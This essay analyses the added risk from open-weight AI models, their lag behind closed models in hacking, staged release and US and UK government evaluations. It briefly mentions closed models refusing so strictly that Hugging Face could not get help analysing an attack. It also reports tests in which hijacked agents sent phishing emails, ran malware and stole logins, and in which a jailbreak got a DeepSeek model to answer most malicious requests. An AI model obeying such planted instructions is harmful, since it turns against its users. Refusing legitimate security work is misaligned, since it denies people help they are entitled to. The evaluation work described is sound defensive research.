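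Casper told the Harvard Gazette that a very large AI-enabled terrorist incident will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. The researchers count an incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They took these thresholds from laws on advanced AI, so they cannot later redefine a smaller attack to fit their predictions.

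The forecast would be wrong if the attackers used a well-protected closed model. Judging this fairly would require setting a standard for good safeguards before the attack. Otherwise, people could decide afterward that any closed model that had helped must have been poorly protected. The forecast also covers two very different possibilities, so even if it were correct, it would not necessarily show that open-weight models were the greater danger.

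If the attackers used a private copy of an open-weight model and destroyed the computer, investigators might never identify the model or even learn that AI was involved. A correct prediction about open weights would therefore be harder to confirm than one about closed models. Even a clear result would concern a single attack, which is too little to establish a general pattern.

Casper also forecast that an open-weight model might match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. Without waiting for an attack, AISI and CAISI could test this by giving the models the same tasks, though the result would only show what criminals could do with an open-weight model.

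## Working out how much risk an open release adds

Even if an open-weight model matched the best closed models at hacking, a government would not know from that alone how much danger the model's release had added. Criminals might already have other tools for the same job, and defenders might already be able to stop the attacks.

### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do. They borrowed the approach from computer security and tried it on two kinds of misuse. One was using a model to search software for flaws:

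1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they could be lone hackers, small groups or governments.
2. Describe the risk without open-weight models. Attackers already had free programs that help find flaws automatically.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies protect their systems in layers, look for flaws themselves and pay outsiders to report them.
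4. Look for evidence of added risk. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open-weight model this way. Closed models were not clearly safer, because searching for flaws is also normal security work and a developer may not be able to tell which customers are criminals.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. They can use the same models on their own software, and they have better access to their own systems than an attacker does.
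6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. The researchers assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically.

The researchers concluded that the added risk was low, but they reached the opposite conclusion about sexualised images of real people made without consent. Photo-editing software could already produce these, but someone can fine-tune an open-weight image generator on a particular person and share the adapted model with people who have no skill. Many of these generators run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop them spreading. The researchers thought it more practical to act against people who distribute the adapted models, which is close to the approach Britain took in its 2026 law on child abuse imagery.

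The conclusion about hacking is now dated. Open-weight models can build working attacks on web browsers, and the developers of the strongest closed models have restricted access to them. The framework treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate threats, so each needs its own analysis. The sixth step is useful here because it shows later readers which assumptions to recheck.

Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Four, including those on hacking and biological weapons, gave no evidence about added risk. The biology study had shown that an open-weight model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that information was also on the internet. Because of these gaps, the studies could not by themselves show whether open weights had increased the danger, though the gaps did not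 make the studies wrong. Some of the 25 authors worked for Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models.

NTIA adopted the idea in its July 2024 report on open weights, and NIST emphasized it more in the second draft of its misuse guidelines. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia, restates all six steps but has no official standing.

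Developers also consider how much risk an open release adds. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the hacking risk of Beam, an open-weight model, as limited, partly because Beam adds little to the tools already available and partly because open release helps defenders. The comparison with existing tools is reasonable, since Beam is better at hacking than other Western open-weight models but worse than the leading ones. However, Reflection chose the comparison and judged the result itself, and it wants to publish the model.

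### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 people attempt a certain kind of attack each year and 1.0 per cent succeed with the tools they have. If a new open-weight model raises the success rate to 1.3 per cent, thirteen people succeed instead of ten, so the release adds three successful attacks a year. This is also a 30 per cent increase, which sounds much worse.

The result depends on the baseline success rate and on how many people attempt the attack. If existing closed models had already raised the rate to 1.2 per cent, the release would add only one success. If the new model made the attack look so easy that 2,000 people attempted it, 26 would succeed, and most of the increase would come from the extra attempts. A trial that compares people with and without a model would not measure that effect. Three more epidemics would also be much worse than three more stolen passwords,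 and a count of successes does not reflect that difference.

Even the change in success rate would be very hard to measure directly. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 20,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1.0 to 1.3 per cent. The largest laboratory trial in biology so far had 153 people in total. For rare and serious crimes, evaluators therefore have to infer the added risk from benchmarks, trials of easier tasks and expert opinion.

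### Whether small steps add up

Critics object that a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5 per cent, the increases compound to about 63 per cent, yet each developer could correctly report that its own model had added very little. Wallace and colleagues raised this concern in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, as did Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint project of Z.ai and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI.

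Recent open-weight models show how this can happen. Their best published ExploitBench score rose from 24 per cent (GLM-5.2) to 74.7 per cent (Kimi K3.1 Pro) in less than five months, though no model scored more than about 22 points above the one before it. These figures only illustrate the pattern, because different organisations ran the tests and benchmark points don't measure risk directly.

One reply is that the increases often overlap, because a criminal who can download one capable model gains little from nine others of the same ability. The 63 per cent figure applies only if every release improves on the best model already available, as these recent models did on ExploitBench.

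Another reply is that defences improve between releases. Software companies fix flaws, so the risk from existing tools may fall even as new models add risk. How much this helps varies, since a browser can update itself within days but a hospital may run the same equipment for years.

A developer may also be right that withholding its model would achieve nothing because a competitor would publish a similar one. But a government can consider releases together, by comparing each new model with the tools people had on a fixed date as well as with the latest alternatives. The tenth release in the example would then show a 63 per cent increase over the tools available on the fixed date, rather than just 5 per cent over the latest alternatives. Tse and colleagues similarly advise developers to review periodically whether the accumulated growth in ability should change their threshold for release.

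Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an estimate of marginal risk isn't enough to decide whether to publish a model. Their framework has no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release. It also covers only kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, is easier to measure. NTIA's commenters disagreed in 2024 about how long it is. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

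In July 2026 AISI published its first study of the lag in hacking. It gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Eighteen tasks suited people with technical training but little knowledge of security, 25 suited people with one to three years' experience in security, 19 required three to ten years, and eight required more than ten.

At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI found the same matches when it used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens for each.

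The lag was longer on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI combined this with the short-task result to get its headline range of 4 to 7 months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been among the best at hacking even when it was new, so its lag on that test was longer than the headline range. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

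The lag seems to have shortened, since open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones in AISI's internal tests. But AISI has not published those tests in detail, and the newer figure rests on two models. The study also came soon after the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that were among the largest advances in hacking AISI had seen. Open-weight models had caught up with the closed models of February, but this did not show how soon they would catch up with the April models.

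The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so $1,000 would cover 80 tasks with Opus 4.5 or nearly 3,600 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. This affects marginal risk because a criminal who can afford more attempts can attack more targets. The figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so actual costs may differ.

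The true lag may be slightly shorter, since the tests probably understated the open-weight models' abilities. AISI also tested only hacking and warned against applying the result to other abilities. A model could be four months behind in hacking but a year behind in virology.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

Epoch AI later estimated a longer lag for a newer model. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. CAISI had put the same model about four months behind the leading American models.

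Differences in the tasks may explain part of this. Epoch AI combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. AISI's short tasks also cover code-breaking, attacks on websites and taking programs apart to see how they work. CAISI used four benchmarks. A model that is weak in one skill will seem further behind on tests that emphasise that skill.

Another possible explanation is the date the researchers counted from. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model scored about the same as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before that date is late March or April, around the time of Mythos Preview, while six to seven months before GLM-5.3's launch in August is January or February. CAISI's estimate of four months, counted back from August, gives April. If Epoch AI counted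 from October, the two organisations' findings are closer than their headline figures.

Closed models also improve in jumps. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in Epoch's hacking index. A tiny difference in an open-weight model's score could therefore change its lag behind closed models by months. If it scored slightly above Mythos Preview, it would have caught up with the closed models of April 2026, but if it scored slightly below, it would match only an earlier, weaker model.

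Chance can also exaggerate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* explains that the first model to pass a given score was probably a little lucky. Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to get a lucky score first.

The lag also depends on the length of the tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* finds that GLM-5.2 performs in a similar range to Opus 4.6 overall, but less reliably. In one set of long attack scenarios, GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages but never finished an attack. Evaluators cannot calculate a lag for finishing those attacks until an open-weight model completes one.

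The testing company Vals found a similar pattern, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED article. Across two simulated break-ins, a restricted version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol completed about 81 per cent of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73 per cent. In the harder one, where the model had to get from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.

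A separate study by Lyptus Research used 291 hacking tasks to estimate that open-weight models lag the best closed models by 5.7 months, as The Decoder reported. Lyptus measures ability by how long a task would take a person, and found that the length of task the best models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Since the lag equals the doubling time, open-weight models could at any given time handle hacking tasks about half as long as the best closed models. However, GPT-5.3-Codex went from handling 3.1-hour tasks to 10.5-hour tasks when it could use ten million tokens instead of two million, so the number of tokens allowed in testing can affect the result more than six months of progress.

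The main recent estimates are:

| Source | Open-weight models | What the tests covered | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Four hacking benchmarks | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | About 15 hacking benchmarks | 6–7 |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | Open models in general | 291 hacking tasks | 5.7 |
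| Epoch AI | Leading models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |

All of these estimates are well under a year. The differences between them are too small, and the methods too varied, to show whether the lag changed between July and October.

### What defenders can do with the time

The time by which open-weight models lag behind closed ones does not measure how much harm they could do. If the best closed models could not do serious damage, an open-weight model four months behind them could not either. If the best closed models could do serious damage, a two-year lag would only postpone the danger. The lag would also shrink if closed models stopped improving, even though nobody had gained a more dangerous model.

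AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before criminals have equally capable models without safeguards. There is some evidence that defenders do this. According to a summary of a paper reproduced by Mediafax, 13 large American companies that Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview disclosed about 120 per cent more software flaws than 267 Chinese technology companies without access. They disclosed only about 40 per cent more than 26 large companies from outside China. Anthropic chose the 13 companies, so they may already have been unusually good at finding flaws.

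A flaw stays dangerous until users install the fix, and the fix itself can show attackers where the weakness is. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The period that matters may therefore be the days before an update arrives, not the months between two models.

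The preparation time also helps some people more than others. Companies with early access to a restricted model can use all of it, while a small business may not know it has begun and depends on its suppliers to find flaws and send out fixes.

### Weak safeguards on a less capable model

Both yardsticks can make a model seem less worrying because a better closed model exists. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, argues that this can be a mistake because the most capable models are not necessarily the riskiest. Its tests found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

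A weaker open-weight model could add more risk than a stronger closed one. Suppose there are 1,000 attackers and the open-weight model raises their success rate by 0.3 percentage points, which adds three successful attacks. A closed model that would raise the rate by two points but blocks nine attackers in ten helps only 100 of them and adds two successes. If it blocked only half of them, it would add ten.

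The argument therefore depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work against real criminals, who can rephrase a request, open another account or use a jailbreak. A high refusal rate in a test is not enough to establish this. Most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models, though investigators are more likely to discover misuse of those models.

SaferAI's tasks were probably closer to ordinary professional work than to the openly criminal requests that GLM-5.2 mostly refused in CAISI's assessment. SaferAI's comparison of the two models' hacking ability is also incomplete, because the benchmark on Opus 4.7 was unfinished. The main point is still sound for open-weight models, because users can remove any refusals these models have.

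Strict refusals have a cost as well, as Hugging Face found when closed models would not help it analyse an attack.

### From test scores to estimated harm

A government deciding how much to spend on defence would rather have an estimate of harm than a benchmark score. Risk modellers try to produce one by estimating how many people would attempt a crime, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would cause, both with and without the model. Where no data exist, they ask experts how a model with a given benchmark score would change each of these quantities.

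Suppose each successful attack in the invented example costs $2 million. Three more successes a year would then add $6 million in annual damage. But the number of attempts, the rise in the success rate and the damage per success are all estimates, and each could easily be three times too high or too low. If all three were wrong in the same direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about $220,000 to $162 million. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out, and the likely range would be roughly $900,000 to $40 million. A minister still couldn't judge from that range whether a $10 million defence programme is worth the money.

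The link between a model's benchmark score and the success rate of real attacks is especially uncertain. Nobody knows how many more attacks would succeed if a model's score on ExploitBench rose from 54 to 75 per cent. To find out, researchers would need records of which models criminals used and how often their attacks failed, and few such records exist for open-weight models.

Expert judgement can substitute for missing evidence but may be badly wrong. Before the laboratory trial at Active Site, forecasters and biology experts greatly overestimated how many novices would finish, with or without a model, even though the question was about one specific experiment. They would probably find it harder to forecast a kind of attack that has never happened.

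Risk models are still useful for finding which uncertainty matters most. If a model's estimate depends mainly on how many people would attempt an attack, another benchmark will not improve the estimate much, but better crime data might.

Tse and colleagues assess the risk qualitatively, considering four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after a capable attacker has modified it, and how well society could withstand the harm. They divide possible attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and organisations with resources like the developer's own. These groups can't be assessed separately, because one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified version for everyone else. Considering several kinds of attacker is more realistic than assuming only one. But the final decision is an overall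 judgement, so two careful people could reach different answers from the same evidence.

### Releasing a model in stages

Even if nobody can estimate the added risk precisely, a developer has options between full release and none. In *Beyond the Binary* (July 2025), the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed that how openly a model is released should depend on how safe it has been shown to be. The think tank pointed out that one company could judge a model too dangerous to release while another published a similar one with hardly any testing.

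Tse and colleagues give a more detailed scheme with three zones. A developer may publish the weights of a green-zone model if the risk would remain acceptable even after other people modified it. The developer should at first limit access to a yellow-zone model, for example by letting approved researchers test it or by keeping it on the company's servers while testing continues. It should suspend the release of a red-zone model.

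They also want the amount of testing to depend on how capable a model is compared with closed ones. A model that exceeds the best closed models should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simple checks. This approach calls for caution because, as SaferAI argues, a model can be less capable than its closed rivals and still more dangerous. Tse and colleagues partly address this by setting a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones.

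Z.ai tried a staged release with GLM-5.3. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.ai offered wider access through its own service, and it released the weights last. When Z.ai launched the model on 14 August, it said it would delay the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai staff helped write the framework that presents this release as an example of good practice.

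The delay gave defenders some warning and Z.ai a last chance to change the model. But two weeks is short when an organisation can take months to update its systems, and anyone could remove the strengthened refusals once the weights were public. A staged release can permanently reduce the danger only if the developer is willing to stop before the final stage.

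## How governments use the assessments, and disputes over independence

Z.ai decided for itself how long to hold back GLM-5.3's weights. Governments can act on evidence about an open-weight model by barring their agencies from buying it, questioning companies that use it, passing laws or pressing the developer to delay release. A decision that follows a test may be unrelated to it, so the best evidence of influence is officials citing the test as a reason.

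### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published test results for three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to NIST, CAISI compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. One of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was also open-weight.

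CAISI's main security findings concerned hijacking and jailbreaks. To test hijacking, it gave AI agents malicious instructions designed to divert them from their users' tasks. Agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak with openly malicious requests, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

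Hijacking mainly endangers the people who use a model, so only the jailbreak result is directly relevant to misuse. The gap between 94 and 8 per cent in that result matters less than it seems for open-weight models, because a determined user can remove the refusals from both DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss. The gap is a better guide to what a casual user could get from them.

NIST's announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The first statement roughly fits the results, since the best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the programming and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. The second goes well beyond them, because CAISI tested only one foreign company's models. A company in any country could neglect safety training, so the results can't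 show whether the models' weaknesses had anything to do with where they came from.

In his blog post *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford objected that NIST's evaluation did not clearly distinguish three ways of using the models. DeepSeek's own service sends users' requests to servers in China, running the weights on one's own machine sends nothing, and privacy with an outside host depends on that host. Hartford thought it misleading to count downloads while warning about national security, because people can run downloaded models privately. He also accused NIST of obscuring these differences on purpose, which is much harder to show.

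Where the model runs matters more for privacy than for CAISI's security tests. A company that runs DeepSeek on its own servers keeps its data in-house, but a malicious email could still hijack its AI agent. The jailbreak result also matters in either case. Other researchers, including SecureBio, have since found weak safeguards in the same family of models. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never refused to answer SecureBio's biology tests.

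CAISI's cost comparison covers one pair of models and does not show that American AI is generally cheaper. CAISI found that one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35 per cent less on average across 13 benchmarks. A year later, two House committees reported that American models could cost up to 30 times more per token than Chinese ones, according to Uren (2026), a commentary first published by Lawfare. Both figures could be right, because a model with more expensive tokens may need fewer of them to finish a task, and the committees looked at newer models.

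CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm, objected on its blog that CAISI had not published the test cases for this finding, and argued that the Action Plan had predetermined the conclusion. The plan did determine what CAISI would investigate. However, CAISI later reported that GLM-5.3 was only about four months behind the leading American models in hacking. It probably would not have published that if it were tailoring its conclusions to suit the administration, which says American AI dominates.

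### How the institutes presented Kimi K3

CAISI's later announcements were plainer. It described Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model at its release and a sign of "growing depth" in China's AI industry, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The 2025 announcement about DeepSeek had "Shortcomings and Risks" in its title. The next one, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, has a neutral title and begins with the finding that the model was about eight months behind.

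AISI and CAISI were similarly restrained in their joint assessment of Kimi K3, published on 23 July 2026. They called it preliminary and wrote that the model performed "significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models". Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, presented this as a challenge to Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese AI. TechInformed's headline was about the simulated network attack that Kimi K3 had completed. Both accounts were accurate, but the journalists drew opposite lessons from the same tests despite the institutes' restrained wording.

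Shen also noted that the comparison did not name the American models. That makes the result less useful for advertising any one company, but it also prevents outsiders from checking it or repeating the comparison with the same models.

Good measurements may not change many minds. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI writes that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, yet people in Washington keep describing China as catching up or winning. When Qian asked people there how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Officials may therefore use test scores mainly to support views they already hold.

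### Citations and coincidences

In April 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees began an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Their letter to Airbnb (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026) cites NIST's DeepSeek evaluation in a footnote, alongside research on DeepSeek by the security firms Cisco and CrowdStrike. This influence is documented but modest, because the chairmen used the government and outside findings to justify their questions and might have asked them anyway.

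The federal ban on DeepSeek is a weaker example of a government using the assessments than it first appears, because its reported grounds are mostly about data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government wide access to companies' records, and people who open an account hand over personal information. The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order is dated 26 June 2026, nine months after CAISI's evaluation, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*.

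The accounts of the order mention outside research but not CAISI's tests. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*, the department warned that the models might contain malware or other security flaws, citing research that had found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Flaws in the app are weak evidence about the models, because people can run them without it.

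Restrictions on DeepSeek also began long before CAISI published anything. The Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025. NASA, the Navy and the Commerce Department also kept it off official devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. The 2026 order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek, which may run entirely on American servers. Hartford's objection applies more strongly to this order than to CAISI's evaluation, because most of the reported reasons for the order concern DeepSeek's own service.

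The influence is clearer in British law, since the government presented the Internet Watch Foundation's counts of abusive images and models as key statistics for its 2026 Act.

### The House committees' report

The committees published their findings on 20 November 2026 in a report titled "Beijing's AI Playbook". Its three case studies, of Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere, are "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The press release was blunter, with a headline that said China was trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models (House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026)).

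In their foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) say they drew on documents and briefings from the three companies, classified briefings, conversations with AI developers and security executives, and closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academic researchers. They also used published research and a September 2026 advisory from the National Security Agency and two other agencies. Academics therefore spoke to the committees directly, but because the meetings were closed, outsiders cannot tell what they said or whether it had any effect.

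The use of CAISI's work is easier to trace. The foreword says NIST identified a model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, as the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. It also cites an American developer's report that the model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. That report matches Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3, so a competitor's finding and an official one support the same warning. The chairmen conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in critical areas such as cybersecurity. CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag supports that conclusion, but Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months does not.

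Uren agreed with the committees' call for the United States to develop better open-weight models, but found their account of the risks to companies "a bit handwavy". The committees warned that Chinese models might have security problems that ordinary tests would miss. Uren replied that this is probably true of any AI system, and that the companies already seemed careful. DoorDash, for instance, treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. The committees accepted that running a model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending data to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

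The evidence about hacking is much more specific, but it concerns a different danger, which is that a criminal can download GLM-5.3 and use it to build attacks. It doesn't suggest that a Chinese model summarising Airbnb's support calls will attack anyone. Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a ban might reduce dependence on China, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from using the same weights.

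Another recommendation, to evaluate Chinese models systematically, would at least expand the institutes' work. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that the report was important because it explained the consequences of not competing seriously in cheap open models. His argument is about industrial policy and would hold even if the models were harmless.

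The investigation may already have changed one company's plans. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models "because of geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Anysphere did not cite a safety test, and it has another reason to switch because its new owner, SpaceX, develops rival models.

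### The companies' letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, reports that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open-weight models led to a public dispute within the industry. Microsoft's letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared on 24 July. PPC Land initially counted 77 signatories. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August.

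The companies' main safety argument is an analogy with open-source software, which they say became secure because many people could inspect and repair it. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The letter cites no study, test or incident. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because nobody can remove a dangerous ability from copies of a model that criminals already have, whereas users of open-source software can install a fix.

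Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that barring American businesses from using them would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wanted mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models from start-ups and universities.

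Amodei disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in an emergency. The argument is plausible but rests on one historical case, the American effort to produce Covid-19 vaccines, and Amodei presented it as a worry to test. He cited the intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment to support the view that rival governments' AI threatens the United States, but that is a separate issue from criminals downloading weights.

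Neither side offered a measurement of whether open weights help attackers or defenders more. Tests before release would answer only part of that question, because they can measure what a model can do but not how quickly hospitals install updates or how many criminals would use the model.

Both sides also have money at stake. Critics accused Anthropic of protecting its closed-model business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Mandatory tests would apply to Anthropic's models too, but open-weight developers might find them harder to pass because users can remove their models' safeguards. On the other side, The State of AI noted that Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models, and that Microsoft earns money from hosting both open and closed models. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard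 questions*, complained that self-interest on all sides had kept the debate shallow.

Anthropic's concerns about hacking may be valid even if the company stands to gain from restrictions. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found the concerns credible, but warned that restrictions could favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

### Money, products, access and secrecy

Similar conflicts affect the research that institutes use, such as AI companies' funding of BioTIER and Meta's stake in Scale. Two organisations that supply evidence to the institutes, Scale and EleutherAI (AISI's partner in research on filtering training data), signed the companies' letter and so took a public position on what governments should do with that evidence.

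Researchers have some protection against funders' influence. SecureBio says it kept its funders out of the work on BioTIER, and Active Site registered its main measure in advance, so it could not quietly replace a disappointing result with a better one. These steps help readers trust a particular result, but they do less to limit funders' influence over which questions researchers study, since a company or government is unlikely to pay for work it considers unimportant. Funding from several sources with different interests is a better remedy for that.

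Security firms have a more obvious incentive to exaggerate the danger, because alarming findings help sell their products. Mindgard has this incentive, and so does CrowdStrike, which sells protection against hackers and said in October that attackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. But CrowdStrike and Cisco also signed the letter defending open weights, so not all their interests favour exaggeration. Security firms often have evidence that nobody else has, because they investigate break-ins for their customers.

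Firms can make their findings more credible by publishing the findings' limits. When A Security reported that DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 for each flaw it found, the firm explained that the figure excluded discovery, reporting and other costs of a full scan, as Infosecurity Magazine noted. Because the weights are public, institutes can also obtain the same model and repeat a firm's test if the firm shares its method.

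A developer that gives AISI or CAISI early access under a voluntary agreement can withdraw it, so an institute might hesitate to publish a harsh result about that developer's model. Open weights largely remove this pressure, since CAISI could download GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai. But the American models in the comparison usually come from companies whose cooperation CAISI needs, and which sometimes supply their models with the filters switched off. An institute therefore has more freedom to criticise the Chinese model than the American ones.

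CAISI's duties add to this imbalance. NIST describes it as the industry's main point of contact for testing and as part of the effort to advance American leadership in AI. CAISI can still measure accurately, but critics have reason to look closely at which models it chooses and how it words the results. Testing jointly with AISI, as on Kimi K3, provides some protection against bias because Britain has less to gain from American leadership. Public benchmarks provide more, since anyone with the hardware can run ExploitBench and compare the scores.

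University researchers face the same problem with access. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, said that some companies offer special access to researchers who study defence, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get (Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*). If companies choose who may study their models, researchers will learn less about the abilities that worry governments most. Academics can study open models without special access, which may be one reason so much independent evidence is about open models.

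Secrecy is the hardest of these problems to solve. CAISI and AISI keep their biology questions private, and the House report has a classified annex. The annex may contain better evidence of the risks than Uren could see, but readers can't check, so it shouldn't count in the argument's favour. A partial remedy for secret test questions is to let a second organisation with the right clearance and expertise run the same test or write its own. The agreement between CAISI's and SecureBio's refusal tests is an example.

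### How quickly the results arrive

The institutes have become much faster. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation included DeepSeek R1, which had been available since January. In 2026 the main results arrived within about a month:

| Model | Launch | Weights public | Official results published | Days from launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 16 June | 17 July | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | Planned by 27 July | 23 July | 7 |
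| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | Late August | 17 September | 34 |

CAISI finished its work on GLM-5.2 after 22 days, and the results were published nine days later. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, so a delay of three or four weeks is comparatively short, and defenders could still use the results to prepare. But the results for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 came too late to affect the decision to publish the weights.

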